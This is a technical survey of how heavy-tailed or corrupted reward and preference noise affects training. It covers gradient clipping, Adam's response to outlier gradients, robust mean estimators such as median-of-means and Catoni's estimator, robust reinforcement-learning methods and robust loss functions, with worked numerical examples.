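In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) infer that the dialogue and summarisation data they used probably contain a small percentage of corrupted labels, because their robust version of DPO did better than the ordinary one on both tasks. This lower figure is compatible with a flip rate of 25%, because their model treats a label as corrupted only if the ordinary randomness of the Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for it, and that randomness already produces many flips on pairs with similar rewards.

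The highest disagreement rates come from robotics. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the task's true reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. Symmetric latent noise can't produce a rate above 50%, however heavy its tails, because it never makes the worse option more likely to be chosen. Unless these rates are a sampling accident, the annotators were probably judging something other than what the reward measured.

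### Why a 25% flip rate says nothing about tails

You can't tell from a flipped label how large the latent error was, so any noise distribution can produce a 25% flip rate if its scale is right. In the table below, each source of error flips exactly 25% of labels at some starting gap. The other columns show what happens on easier pairs.

| Source of the flips | Starting gap | Twice the gap | Ten times the gap |
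|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | 25% | 8.9% | below 10⁻⁹% |
| Logistic noise | 25% | 10% | 0.002% |
| Cauchy noise | 25% | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Annotator clicks the wrong button on a quarter of pairs | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The tail shows up only in how quickly the flip rate falls as the gap grows, so a researcher needs pairs whose gaps are known independently of the labels. A single average over a dataset mixes easy and hard pairs and could come from any row. A flip rate of 3% on obvious pairs would not establish Cauchy noise, because annotators who click the wrong button 3% of the time would produce it too. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare several sizes of large gap, because making the gap ten times larger again cuts the rate to 0.3% under Cauchy noise but leaves it at 3% if the cause is careless clicking.

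None of the disagreement studies above reports flip rates by true gap. *Diverging Preferences* comes closest by reporting strong disagreements, but "strong" there refers to how strongly annotators felt, and many of the disagreements come from differences in taste.

### Votes, engagement and automated judges

SHP, one of the datasets in the optimal-transport study, derives its comparisons from votes on Reddit comments. A comment with 4,000 votes and a comment with 40 both beat a comment with 3, and DPO receives the same label for both, so a heavy tail in the vote counts can't enlarge the update. The labels can still be wrong, for instance because an early comment had more readers. The study flags 48% of SHP's labels as noisy, which would make them little better than coin tosses if that estimate is right, but this is again a flip rate and doesn't measure how heavy the tail is.

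If a developer uses the number of votes itself as the reward, the reward has the same tail as the vote count. A heavy tail is plausible because votes often lead to more votes, since comments near the top of a page attract more readers. Taking logarithms would turn a power-law tail into an exponential one, a fact the Hill estimator also relies on. The developer would then be rewarding ratios, so going from 10 votes to 100 would count as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

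Automated judges usually pick a winner or give a score on a fixed scale, so a single judgment can't be extreme. Their documented weakness is closer to persistent reward error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that language-model judges consistently picked a winner even where human annotators disagreed, and favoured responses with particular qualities.

None of these studies measured the tail of vote counts, viewing times, completion times, payments or automated judges' scores, though other studies may well have. Kwa and colleagues mention that financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, but don't measure them. They give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which a huge gain or loss is a correct reward that clipping would hide, like the exceptional program speeds in the previous section.

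## Does limiting the size of the gradient repair the update?

Limiting the size of the gradient, or clipping, stops one extreme error from moving the model far, and developers of large language models do it routinely. *High-Probability Convergence of Clipped SGD* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2026) lists BERT, GPT-3 and LLaMA among the models trained with clipping. But with the usual form of clipping, one extreme error can still determine the direction of a step, and every form can change the point that training converges to.

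### Clipping, normalisation and sign updates

Let g be a gradient with one component per parameter, and let ‖g‖ be its length. The common methods replace g with one of the following:

clipped gradient = g · min(1, λ/‖g‖)
normalised gradient = g/‖g‖
sign gradient = (sign g₁, sign g₂, …)

Clipping at level λ leaves the gradient g alone if it is shorter than λ and otherwise shrinks it to length λ without changing its direction. Normalisation gives every gradient a length of 1. The sign update keeps only the sign of each component, so it usually changes the direction as well as the length.

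For the gradient (3, −4), which has length 5, clipping at 1 and normalisation both give (0.6, −0.8), and the sign update gives (1, −1). For (0.03, −0.04), clipping changes nothing, but normalisation and the sign update give the same results as before. Their steps don't get shorter as the model nears its optimum unless the developer lowers the learning rate.

### Clipping the batch or each example

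Training code normally averages the gradients of a batch and clips the result once. Suppose a model has one parameter and a batch holds 63 gradients of +1 and one of −1,000. The average is −14.6, and clipping it at 1 gives −1, so the model takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction. If the developer clips each gradient at 1 before averaging, the −1,000 becomes −1 and the average is 62/64, or 0.97.

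The order of limiting and averaging matters for random errors too. The average of 64 Cauchy errors is as noisy as a single one, so if the developer averages first, the other 63 examples don't reduce the noise. If the true gradient is half the scale of the noise, the batch average has the right sign 65% of the time, and clipping that average doesn't change its sign. If the developer instead takes the sign of each example's gradient and then averages the signs, the result has the right sign about 99% of the time.

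In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) tested per-example clipping by training AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100.

| Method | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 58.0% | 119 minutes |
| Clipping the batch average | 58.8% | 122 minutes |
| Clipping each example | 64.6% | 162 minutes |

The extra time does not explain the gain from per-example clipping, which had already reached 64.4% on the validation data after 119 minutes, against 58.9% for the other two methods. Batch clipping had little effect because its threshold was so high that it changed only about 0.13% of the gradients, but other thresholds did no better. Nobile and Grohs suggest that a few examples had very large gradients and that only per-example clipping controlled them.

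Per-example clipping is slower because the software has to compute the length of every example's gradient. When Nobile and Grohs tried it on the language model GPT-2, the slowdown outweighed the benefit. Developers often process a large batch in pieces to save memory, and clipping the gradient of each piece is a compromise that adds almost no computing time. If the batch of 64 above were split into eight pieces of eight, this would give seven values of +1 and one of −1, for an average of 0.75.

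In GPT-2 training with 64 pieces per batch, clipping each piece gave a slightly lower final validation loss than clipping once, at all three learning rates tested. At the best learning rate, the loss was 3.283 instead of 3.292.

None of these experiments used preference data. In DPO, per-example clipping would limit the very large gradients that long or unusual responses can produce. Its effect on flipped labels depends on the clipping level. In the earlier example, Cauchy noise flips 6.3% of the labels on pairs with a true gap of 5. If the gradient of every margin has length 1, a clipping level of 1 changes nothing, because no comparison has a weight above 1. A level of 0.1 limits the flipped pairs enough to raise the fitted margin from 2.7 to 5.0, which happens to equal the true gap. But a level of 0.01 would raise it to 7.3, and the developer can't tell from the labels alone which level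 is right. A low level also slows learning from correctly labelled pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

Clipping helps even less when the reward error is persistent. If a reward model slightly overrates one kind of response, it produces many gradients of ordinary length that all point in the same wrong direction.

### Guarantees when the noise has a mean

Clipping makes SGD much more reliable if the noise has mean zero and a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2. For convex losses, El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues prove a bound on how far the loss remains above its minimum after K updates. If K is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess is at most a constant times the larger of

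A/K and σR · (max(B, log(12/δ))/K)^((p−1)/p).

Here σ is the scale of the noise, R bounds the initial distance from the optimum, and A and B depend on R and the curvature of the loss.

In a long training run, the second term dominates. At p = 1.5, halving it takes 8 times as many updates, the same factor as when averaging stable noise of index 1.5 without clipping, so heavy-tailed noise still takes many updates to average out even with clipping.

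Clipping improves on plain SGD by making very bad runs rarer. Lowering δ from 1% to 0.1% raises log(12/δ) from 7.1 to 9.4, so clipped SGD needs at most about a third more updates to keep the same bound, whereas plain SGD needs about 100 times as many as before at a tail index of 1.5. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues also prove that no fixed learning rate and clipping level can improve on their bound by more than logarithmic factors.

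For non-convex losses, Nobile and Grohs prove that per-example clipping achieves the best possible rate. They clip the k-th example in the batch at a level that grows in proportion to k^(1/p). To set this level, the developer needs to know p and a bound on the size of the gradients.

For a true power law, p must be smaller than the tail index, which makes the guaranteed rate slower. Nekrasova and colleagues instead assume only that the chance of noise larger than u is at most (σ/u)^a. Under this condition, they get the rate for a itself when a is below 2. At a = 2, they prove that an extra logarithmic factor is unavoidable. Their results also allow the noise to grow with the gradient, and the additional error this causes shrinks faster than the main term.

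### Noise without a mean

Cauchy noise has no mean, so it requires a different argument. If the noise is symmetric, we can instead define the true gradient as the center of the noisy gradients' distribution.

Clipped, normalised and sign updates all have bounded size, so their averages exist whatever the noise. For one parameter with true gradient g, Cauchy noise of scale 1 and a sign update, the average update is the chance that the noisy gradient is positive minus the chance that it is negative:

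average update = (2/π) · arctan(g).

The average step is 0.06 at g = 0.1 and 0.5 at g = 1, and it is zero only when g is zero, so it always points the right way. The random part of each step is never larger than 2, so lowering the learning rate reduces the noise again. But the update loses most of the information about the gradient's size. For example, gradients of 10 and 100 give average steps of 0.94 and 0.99.

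Jakovetić and colleagues developed this approach for a wide class of bounded updates and strongly convex losses. They assumed the noise has a finite average size, which excludes the Cauchy distribution. *Nonlinear Stochastic Gradient Descent and Heavy-tailed Noise* (Armacki, Yu and colleagues, 2024) removed that condition and extended the analysis to non-convex losses.

*Sharp High-Probability Rates for Nonlinear SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise via Symmetrization* (Armacki, Bajović and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper analysis, showing that under symmetric noise, halving the target gradient size takes 16 times as many samples, however heavy the tails are. Methods that rely on a finite p-th moment need 32 times as many samples for the same halving at p = 1.5 and about 8,000 times as many at p = 1.1, so assuming symmetry helps most when the tails are extreme.

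The evidence for symmetry that Armacki and colleagues cite comes mostly from gradient histograms of image-recognition networks. The symmetry may not hold when training uses ratings, because on a scale from 1 to 10, a response that deserves a 9 can be rated 8 points too low but only 1 point too high.

### Lopsided noise

Suppose the noise in the gradient is +99 with probability 0.01 and −1 otherwise. Its mean is 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. Clipping the noise at 1 turns +99 into +1, and the mean becomes 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98.

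Now let the true gradient be x, so that the optimum is at x = 0. Clipped training settles where the average clipped gradient is zero, which depends on the clipping level:

| Clipping level | Mean of the clipped noise | Standard deviation of the clipped noise | Where training settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.98 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.89 | 1.1 | 0.90 |
| 50 | −0.49 | 5.1 | 0.49 |
| 99 | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |

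A sign update settles at x = 1, where the noisy gradient's median is zero. Clipping at a low level settles near the same point, and raising the level moves the result towards the point where the gradient's mean is zero.

Whether 0.99 is a bad answer depends on what the +99 values are. If they are clerical errors and the other gradients are correct, the right answer is 1, and clipping at 1 gives nearly that. If they come from real but rare successes, such as an exceptionally fast program, clipping removes most of their contribution.

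In the second case, clipping the batch average works better, because some of the noise cancels before clipping. At x = 0, the average update is −0.20 when clipping the average of each batch of 64, compared with −0.98 when clipping each example, for any batch size.

Nekrasova and colleagues use two-valued noise to prove that a fixed clipping level can leave a permanent error. They construct a convex loss whose slope is smaller than the clipping bias, so the average update pushes the parameter away from the optimum. For noise with tail index a, the remaining error is of order R · σ^a/λ^(a−1) when the clipping level λ is large. At an index of 1.5, doubling λ reduces this error by only about 30%. In these results, the developer can choose any clipping level, but the learning rate must still suit the noise.

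If only a small share s of the noise comes from a lopsided distribution, the damage is limited. Armacki and colleagues (2024) prove that training then reaches a point where the squared gradient is at most a constant times s/(1 − s).

Their 2025 paper proposes a way to make the noise symmetric. At each update, the developer computes one noisy gradient at the current parameters and another at a fixed reference point. The developer then subtracts the second from the first and adds the exact gradient at the reference point:

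new gradient = noisy gradient(current) − noisy gradient(reference) + exact gradient(reference).

The remaining noise is the difference between two independent errors, which is symmetric if both errors have the same distribution. In the example above, this difference is 0 about 98% of the time and +100 and −100 about 1% of the time each, so clipping it introduces no bias. The theorem requires continuous noise, but slightly spreading out the two values each error can take would meet that condition.

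An exact gradient at the reference point is hard to get because it requires feedback without noise. Armacki and colleagues also analyse a version that estimates this gradient from a batch of noisy ones, but that analysis again requires the noise to have a finite moment of order above 1, so it doesn't cover Cauchy noise.

### Raising the clipping level

When the mean is the right target, a developer can reduce the bias by using a higher clipping level in longer runs. For noise with tail index a between 1 and 2, the bounds on the bias and variance of a clipped gradient scale as

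bias ∝ λ^(1−a), variance ∝ λ^(2−a).

Averaging K clipped gradients divides the variance by K but leaves the bias unchanged. If λ is the clipping level and a is the tail index, the squared bias and the variance of the average are of the same order when λ^a is proportional to K, so the best clipping level grows like K^(1/a). When a is 1.5, the best level for a run 1,000 times as long is 100 times as high.

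Nekrasova and colleagues tested this on the loss x²/2 with lopsided power-law noise of index 1.5, averaging over 1,024 runs. With fixed levels between 0.1 and 4, the error eventually stopped falling, and it ended lower when the level was higher. When they chose the level according to the length of the run, longer runs kept giving lower error, up to the longest run of a million updates. In Nobile and Grohs's experiments on real data, however, a constant level seemed to work better than the rising one their proof requires.

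In *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023) apply a rising limit to temporal-difference learning, which estimates the total future reward from each state. At step t, their method skips the update if the gradient is longer than a limit proportional to t^(1/p), where p is the order of a finite moment of the reward.

Cayci and Eryilmaz simulated a process with 64 states and added noise with tail index 1.4 to the rewards, which gave the rewards a mean but infinite variance. The plain method's average squared error did not converge and sometimes grew, even though they used a small learning rate, averaged the parameters over time and kept them within a fixed distance of zero. The robust method converged with the same rewards and learning rate.

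The guaranteed rate has exponent (p−1)/p, the same as for clipped SGD. At that rate, halving the squared error takes about 11 times as many steps when p is close to 1.4. Under an extra condition on the features that describe the states, the factor falls to about 6. Cayci and Eryilmaz cite the running times of search algorithms and wireless transmission times as real examples of negative rewards with infinite variance. Their proof covers only estimates that are linear in fixed features, so it doesn't directly apply to PPO's critic for a language model, which is a neural network.

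### Adam's memory of an outlier

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient:

m := β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g
v := β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²
step = learning rate × m/√v.

(A small constant added to √v prevents division by zero, and a correction applies early in training.)

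Suppose one parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that m and v are both 1, and then a single gradient of −1,000 arrives. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m drops to −99 and √v rises to 32. The resulting step is about three times the usual length and in the wrong direction. It is the first of 44 consecutive steps in that direction, which together undo about 30 normal steps.

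After that the direction is right again, but v remains high. Steps are still only 5% of their normal length a thousand updates after the outlier, and they return to half their normal length only after about 5,800. Setting β₂ to 0.95 makes v decay faster. The outlier then undoes about 5 normal steps, and steps return to half their normal length after about 190 updates.

Clipping the gradient at 1 before it enters the running averages prevents nearly all of this, because m falls only to 0.8 and v stays at 1. However, the clipping threshold has to suit the size of ordinary gradients. If it is so low that clipping shrinks every gradient by the same factor, that factor cancels in m/√v and the steps are the same size as without clipping.

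### Large gradients without label errors

Gradients can be heavy-tailed even when every label is correct. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues cite observations of heavy-tailed gradient noise in the pre-training of BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words without human judgements. Nekrasova and colleagues cite a 2021 result that SGD can produce heavy-tailed parameters from light-tailed data.

A one-parameter linear model shows how this can happen. The loss is steeper for examples with large inputs, so a learning rate that suits most examples may be too high for a few. Suppose that four examples in five halve the distance to the optimum, while the fifth makes the parameter overshoot and land twice as far away on the other side. Each update then multiplies the average squared distance by

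0.8 × (½)² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.

Ordinary small errors in the ratings add a little to the average squared distance at each update, so it grows without limit even though most updates bring the parameter closer. Halving the learning rate changes the two factors from ½ and 2 to ¾ and ½, which lowers the multiplier for the squared distance from 1 to 0.5. The variance then stays finite with the same labels.

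## Do medians and truncated means recover the true average reward?

Gradient clipping acts on an extreme reward only after that reward has entered the gradient. A developer can instead estimate the average reward with a formula that is less sensitive to extreme values. Given enough data, such robust averages recover the true mean, and they are much less likely than the ordinary average to be badly wrong. They can't recover a true mean under Cauchy noise, because a Cauchy distribution has no mean.

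### Three robust averages

Suppose nine ratings of one response are 4, 6, 5, 7, 5, 6, 3, 4 and 95. The first eight average 5, and the last is an error that raises the ordinary mean to 15.

The truncated mean replaces every reward beyond a limit with zero before averaging. With a limit of 10, the mean is 40/9, or about 4.4, which is slightly low because the zero still counts as one of the nine ratings. If every rating and the limit were 100 points higher, the truncated mean would be about 93, although the correct ratings would average 105. A developer would therefore have to centre reward-model scores around zero before truncating them.

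Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a limit that rises as data accumulate. For the t-th reward it is

(u · t / log(1/δ))^(1/p),

where δ is the failure probability that the developer will accept, p is the order of a finite moment (above 1 and at most 2), and u is an upper bound on that moment. With p = 2, u = 30 and δ = 5%, the limit rises from 3.2 for the first rating to 9.5 for the ninth. It removes the 95 but also three correct ratings, which lowers the estimate to 2.6. The formula suits larger samples. By the thousandth rating the limit is about 100, which would let a 95 through, but one such error would then shift the average by only 0.09.

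Median-of-means divides the rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. Three blocks of three, in the order above, have averages of 5, 6 and 34, so the estimate is 6. The outlier distorts only its own block's average, but it still has a small effect on the estimate. Because the distorted average is the highest of the three, the median is the larger of the other two.

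Catoni's estimator, named after the statistician Olivier Catoni, keeps every reward but weakens the pull of distant ones. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards*, define it with the function

Ψ(z) = log(1 + z + z²/2) for z ≥ 0, and Ψ(z) = −Ψ(−z) for z < 0.

The estimate is the value m at which the pulls of all the rewards balance:

Ψ(θ(x₁ − m)) + … + Ψ(θ(xₙ − m)) = 0.

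If Ψ(z) were z, m would be the ordinary mean. Ψ(z) is close to z when z is small, but it grows only logarithmically when z is large. θ sets which distances count as large. For the nine ratings, the estimate is 9.9 with θ = 0.1, 7.0 with θ = 0.5, and 6.0 with θ = 2.

| Estimate | Last rating is 95 | Last rating is 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 15 | 1,060 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |
| Truncated mean, limit 10 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
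| Median-of-means, three blocks | 6 | 6 |
| Catoni's estimator, θ = 0.5 | 7.0 | 10.6 |

### How reliable the estimates are

Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, compare the guarantees for the ordinary mean and median-of-means. Suppose n independent rewards have a finite moment of order p. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of each estimate is at most a constant times

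ordinary mean: (1/δ)^(1/p) · n^(−(p−1)/p)
median-of-means: (log(1/δ))^((p−1)/p) · n^(−(p−1)/p).

The table shows the part that depends on δ when the failure probability is 0.001.

| Order p of the finite moment | Ordinary mean | Median-of-means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (finite variance) | 31.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 1.9 |
| 1.1 | 534 | 1.2 |

As data accumulate, both bounds shrink at the same rate, so median-of-means doesn't avoid the slow convergence that heavy tails cause. It does make very bad estimates rarer, just as clipping makes very bad training runs rarer.

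The logarithm comes from the use of blocks. The median can be badly wrong only if at least half of the block averages are badly wrong. If each block average has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that most of them are is 5.8% with 5 blocks, 0.4% with 15 and 0.04% with 25. More blocks also mean fewer ratings in each, so the developer can't keep adding blocks indefinitely. For a failure probability of δ, the theorem that Zhu and colleagues use sets the number of blocks to 8 · log(2/δ), rounded up. A failure probability of 0.001 therefore requires 61 blocks of at least two ratings each, or at least 122 ratings in total.

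The table leaves out the constants, which favour the ordinary mean. When the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality gives the ordinary mean a constant of 1, while the truncated-mean bound quoted by Zhuang and Sui has a constant of 4. If the rewards are centred, the truncated mean's full factor at δ = 0.001 is 10.5, a third of the ordinary mean's 31.6. At δ = 0.05, the truncated mean's factor is 6.9 and the ordinary mean's is 4.5, so the ordinary mean has the better guarantee. Robust averages are most useful to a developer who needs very high confidence or makes so many estimates that rare failures are bound to occur.

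### From bandits to reinforcement learning

Bandit algorithms make many such estimates. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and tries to keep its regret low, where regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits*, credit Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi with bringing truncation and median-of-means to heavy-tailed bandits in 2013.

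Many of these algorithms choose the option with the highest plausible average, which is the estimate plus a margin for uncertainty. A margin has more chances to fail over a long run, so δ has to shrink as the run goes on. The ordinary mean's margin contains a power of 1/δ, and Zhuang and Sui explain that this margin then grows with time until the algorithm chooses almost at random. A robust average's margin contains only log(1/δ), so it still shrinks as data accumulate.

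No estimator can make these problems easy. Zhuang and Sui reproduce the 2013 paper's construction, where all the information lies in rare rewards. In one instance with finite variance, the best option gives a reward of 100 once in 10,000 tries and the others give 100 once in 20,000, so their average rewards are 0.01 and 0.005. A learner would typically try the best option thousands of times before seeing its first reward, and truncating at any limit below 100 would make all the options look worthless.

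Zhuang and Sui extend robust averaging to reinforcement learning, where actions also affect the learner's next state. Their Heavy-Q-Learning modifies Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. Heavy-Q-Learning sets to zero any reward whose size exceeds a limit, which rises with the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state. It also enlarges the bonus for exploring. Median-of-means would be awkward here because the algorithm would have to recompute its estimates from the full history at every step.

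They tested this method and a related one on two small synthetic problems with symmetric stable noise of index 1.1, which has a finite mean but infinite variance. The standard methods got more reward at first but settled on worse policies. The robust methods explored for longer and got more reward in total.

Heavy-DQN applies the same truncation to a neural network. The network rarely receives the same state twice, so the method groups similar states and uses an approximate visit count n for each group and action. The limit is (C · n)^(1/p), and the developer tunes C. Zhuang and Sui used p = 1.05 and found that C = 0.015 worked best. These values give a limit of about 1.5 after 100 visits and 118 after 10,000.

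The test task was MountainCar, where an agent must drive an underpowered car up a hill. The rewards carried noise from a stable distribution with index 1.1 and scale 5. Over 24 runs, Heavy-DQN quickly approached the best policy, while agents with unclipped rewards or rewards clipped to a fixed range got stuck in worse policies. The fixed range, −5 to 5, was tuned, so the comparison suggests that a rising limit works better than a reasonable constant one, though it covers only one simple task.

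Truncation and median-of-means are hard to use when each decision involves a different option. Wang and colleagues point out that median-of-means methods for bandits need repeated rewards for the same option. Truncation depends on the size of the rewards, so its uncertainty remains even if the noise vanishes. Wang and colleagues instead fit a linear reward model with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Their contribution is an algorithm that updates the fit with each new reward without storing earlier ones.

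They tested the new method over 18,000 rounds with Student-t noise of 2.1 degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance of 21. Its regret was close to that of an earlier Huber method, and it ran more than 800 times as fast. Ordinary least squares did much worse. Under normal noise, the new method performed about as well as least squares, but a truncation method did poorly because it discarded useful rewards. The Huber method requires a bound on the size of the noise in advance.

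Ye and colleagues use Catoni's robust mean estimator for contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a description of the situation before each choice. Their reward model can be nonlinear. They compare candidate models by the difference in their squared errors and apply the estimator to the noisy part of that difference. Their regret bound depends on the variance of the rewards and only logarithmically on their range.

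This would help with the capped Cauchy errors discussed earlier because their range far exceeds their standard deviation, though their standard deviation is also large. When the variances are unknown, the guarantee also depends on the fourth moment of the noise. Ye and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and say the algorithms are not easy to implement.

### Student-t noise in control tasks

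Zhu and colleagues tested median-of-means in offline reinforcement learning, which uses only logged data, by adding Student-t noise directly to rewards. Their method ROAM estimates how much reward a given policy would earn. It splits the logged episodes into K parts and fits a separate value function, which predicts total future reward, to each part. It then takes the median of the K predictions for every state and action. A second method, ROOM, uses the same medians to choose actions.

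A second version of ROOM replaces the median with a low quantile of the K predictions. This guards against actions that look good only because the log contains few examples of them.

The noise added to each reward was

κ · T/σ²,

where T is a draw from a Student-t distribution and κ is 1 or 2. The variance of a Student-t can be infinite, so Zhu and colleagues took σ to be the standard deviation after trimming the extremes, with a trimming parameter of 0.02. As printed, the formula divides by σ² instead of σ. If the trimming removes 1% from each end, the typical error at two degrees of freedom is then only about 40% as large as under normal noise. This should make the heavy-tailed settings easier, yet all the methods still made their largest errors there.

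For the first test, Zhu and colleagues trained a policy on Cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. They logged 100 episodes in which the policy acted at random 5% of the time, added the noise, and estimated the value of the original policy. They repeated this 100 times for each setting, with K = 5. ROAM was more accurate than the standard method, but its advantage shrank as the degrees of freedom increased. Across their settings, they report root-mean-square errors between 1.5 and 30 times smaller than those of the non-robust methods.

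The median was essential to this gain. Averaging the five models' predictions instead performed poorly, so fitting five models rather than one was not enough. A truncated mean improved on one of the ordinary estimators but was generally less accurate than median-of-means. The most accurate version took the median inside every round of fitting, but the proofs don't cover it because the five models are then no longer independent.

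The proofs don't fully explain the main results either. With K = 5 blocks, the theorem's formula gives a failure probability above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence for using five blocks is experimental. On Cartpole, ROAM beat the standard method for every K from 3 to 10, and the best K depended on the method and the degrees of freedom.

The policy-learning test on Cartpole used 400 logged episodes. ROOM had lower regret than both the standard method and a cautious method that subtracts two standard deviations from an average prediction. The low-quantile version of ROOM did better still.

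Zhu and colleagues then used D4RL, a set of benchmark datasets for simulated robots. They added noise in the same way and trained neural networks for a million steps, with five runs per task. ROOM built on an algorithm called SQL beat plain SQL on every dataset, by 30% on one running task and 200% on the kitchen tasks. Averaging the networks again failed to help, and it lowered performance because each network had less data to learn from.

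They also built ROOM on a second algorithm, IQL. The table gives ROOM's score divided by plain IQL's, first for the median version and then for a version that takes the lowest of the five predictions.

| Simulated robot | Data from an expert policy | Data from a medium policy | Medium policy's training history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1.04 / 1.03 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.04 / 1.02 |
| Walker | 1.02 / 1.02 | 1.31 / 1.40 | 1.56 / 0.95 |
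| Hopper | 1.89 / 2.14 | 1.32 / 1.28 | 1.15 / 1.20 |

The gains are large for the hopper, but the half-cheetah hardly benefits. The middle gain is 15% for the median version and 3% for the lowest-prediction version, so the largest gains are not typical.

A further test on the half-cheetah compared two cautious ways of combining predictions from ten networks: taking the lowest, or subtracting two standard deviations from the average. Both worked almost equally well with clean rewards. With the noise added, taking the lowest prediction still worked, but subtracting standard deviations failed completely. An outlier inflates the standard deviation, as it does in GRPO's advantage formula.

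### What a robust average cannot recover

Under Cauchy noise, an estimator can at best recover the centre of the distribution, and median-of-means does this poorly. Averaging within blocks does not reduce the noise, so splitting 256 ratings into 16 blocks gives an estimate about as noisy as the median of 16 ratings. The plain median of all 256 is about four times as precise.

If the noise is asymmetric but has a mean, the plain median converges to the wrong value, and so does median-of-means if its blocks are small. In the earlier example, the noise is +99 with probability 1% and −1 otherwise, so its mean is zero. Most blocks of 68 or fewer contain no +99, so with enough blocks the estimate is −1. With blocks of 100, the typical block contains one +99 and the estimate is zero. For a failure probability of 0.001, the developer would need 61 such blocks, or 6,100 ratings. This problem did not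 arise in the tests by Zhu and colleagues because Student-t noise is symmetric.

Robust averages are also somewhat less accurate than the ordinary mean when the noise is normal. The median of five block averages, for example, needs about 43% more data to reach the same accuracy. In ROAM and ROOM, each of the five models also has to learn a complicated function from a fifth of the data. Total training computation need not rise much, because each model trains on less data, but every prediction requires running all five models instead of one.

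These tests used bandit simulations and control tasks, not language-model preference training. If a preference dataset has only one rating per response, a developer has no block of ratings to average. An automated judge could supply more, but 122 ratings per response would be expensive.

Following ROAM, a developer could instead split the dataset, train five reward models and use their median score. One absurd rating would then affect only one of the five models. But if the annotators consistently overrate long answers, all five models would probably learn to overrate them, and the median would be wrong too.

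## Which loss functions limit an outlier's pull, and at what cost?

Most preference datasets have too few ratings per response for a robust average, but a developer can still change the training loss. Some losses limit the effect of an extreme rating, and others reduce it almost to zero. The main drawback is that they also reduce the effect of correct feedback that is far from the model's predictions.

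### The pull of one rating

Suppose we fit a single number to a set of ratings. Let u be the size of a rating's residual in units of a chosen scale. We call the slope of the loss at u the rating's pull, because it measures how strongly that rating draws the fitted number towards itself.

The influence function turns this into a prediction. If we add a small share s of ratings with residual u, the fitted number moves by about

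s · pull(u) / (average slope of the pull over the original ratings).

The denominator is the same whichever rating we add, so the ratings with the largest pull move the fit most. For the squared loss u²/2, the pull is u and the denominator is 1. Adding 1% more ratings, each with a residual of 100, therefore moves the fit by about 1.

The absolute loss |u| has a pull of 1 at every distance. The Huber loss is u²/2 up to a threshold k and a straight line of slope k beyond it. A Student-t loss is the negative logarithm of the Student-t density. Leaving out constants, this is

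(ν+1)/2 · log(1 + u²/ν),

and differentiating it gives

pull = (ν+1)u / (ν + u²).

| Loss | Residual 1 | Residual 3 | Residual 10 | Residual 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Absolute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 1 | 1.345 | 1.345 | 1.345 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Student-t, ν = 1 (Cauchy) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The absolute and Huber losses are bounded, so an outlier's pull can't exceed a fixed limit, but it doesn't shrink as the outlier gets further away. The Student-t losses are both bounded and redescending, which means their pull peaks at u = √ν and then falls towards zero, so a rating that is far enough away has almost no effect.

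The previous section used nine ratings whose last value, 95, was an error. The other eight average 5. With a scale of 1, the Huber loss gives an estimate of 5.22, which stays the same if the error grows to 9,500. The Cauchy loss gives 5.006, and the larger error moves the estimate even closer to 5.

For this one-parameter model, using the Huber loss is the same as clipping each example's gradient at k. In a larger model the two methods differ, because a robust loss limits only the pull, while clipping limits the whole gradient.

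### The price of ignoring outliers

Robust losses waste some information when the errors are normal. If the standard deviation is one scale unit, the absolute loss needs about 57% more ratings than the squared loss for the same accuracy, the Cauchy loss about 31% more, and the Huber loss only 5% more. With Cauchy errors, the squared loss never becomes accurate, and the absolute loss needs about 23% more ratings than the Cauchy loss.

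A second drawback of redescending losses is that they aren't convex, so gradient descent can get stuck at a poor local minimum, which can't happen with a convex loss. With the Cauchy loss, the result depends on where the fit starts. If it starts at 15, the mean of the nine ratings, small steps lead to 5.006. If it starts anywhere above about 85, they lead to 94.9, because the eight correct ratings are then far from the estimate and have a combined pull of less than 0.2. A common precaution is to fit a convex loss first and start the redescending fit from that result.

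The Cauchy estimate also depends on the chosen scale. With a scale of 100, the rating of 95 is less than one scale unit from the estimate, which is 11.2. With a scale of 0.1, a rating one point away counts as an outlier. The loss then has a separate local minimum near each of the six distinct ratings, and the fit stops at one close to its starting point.

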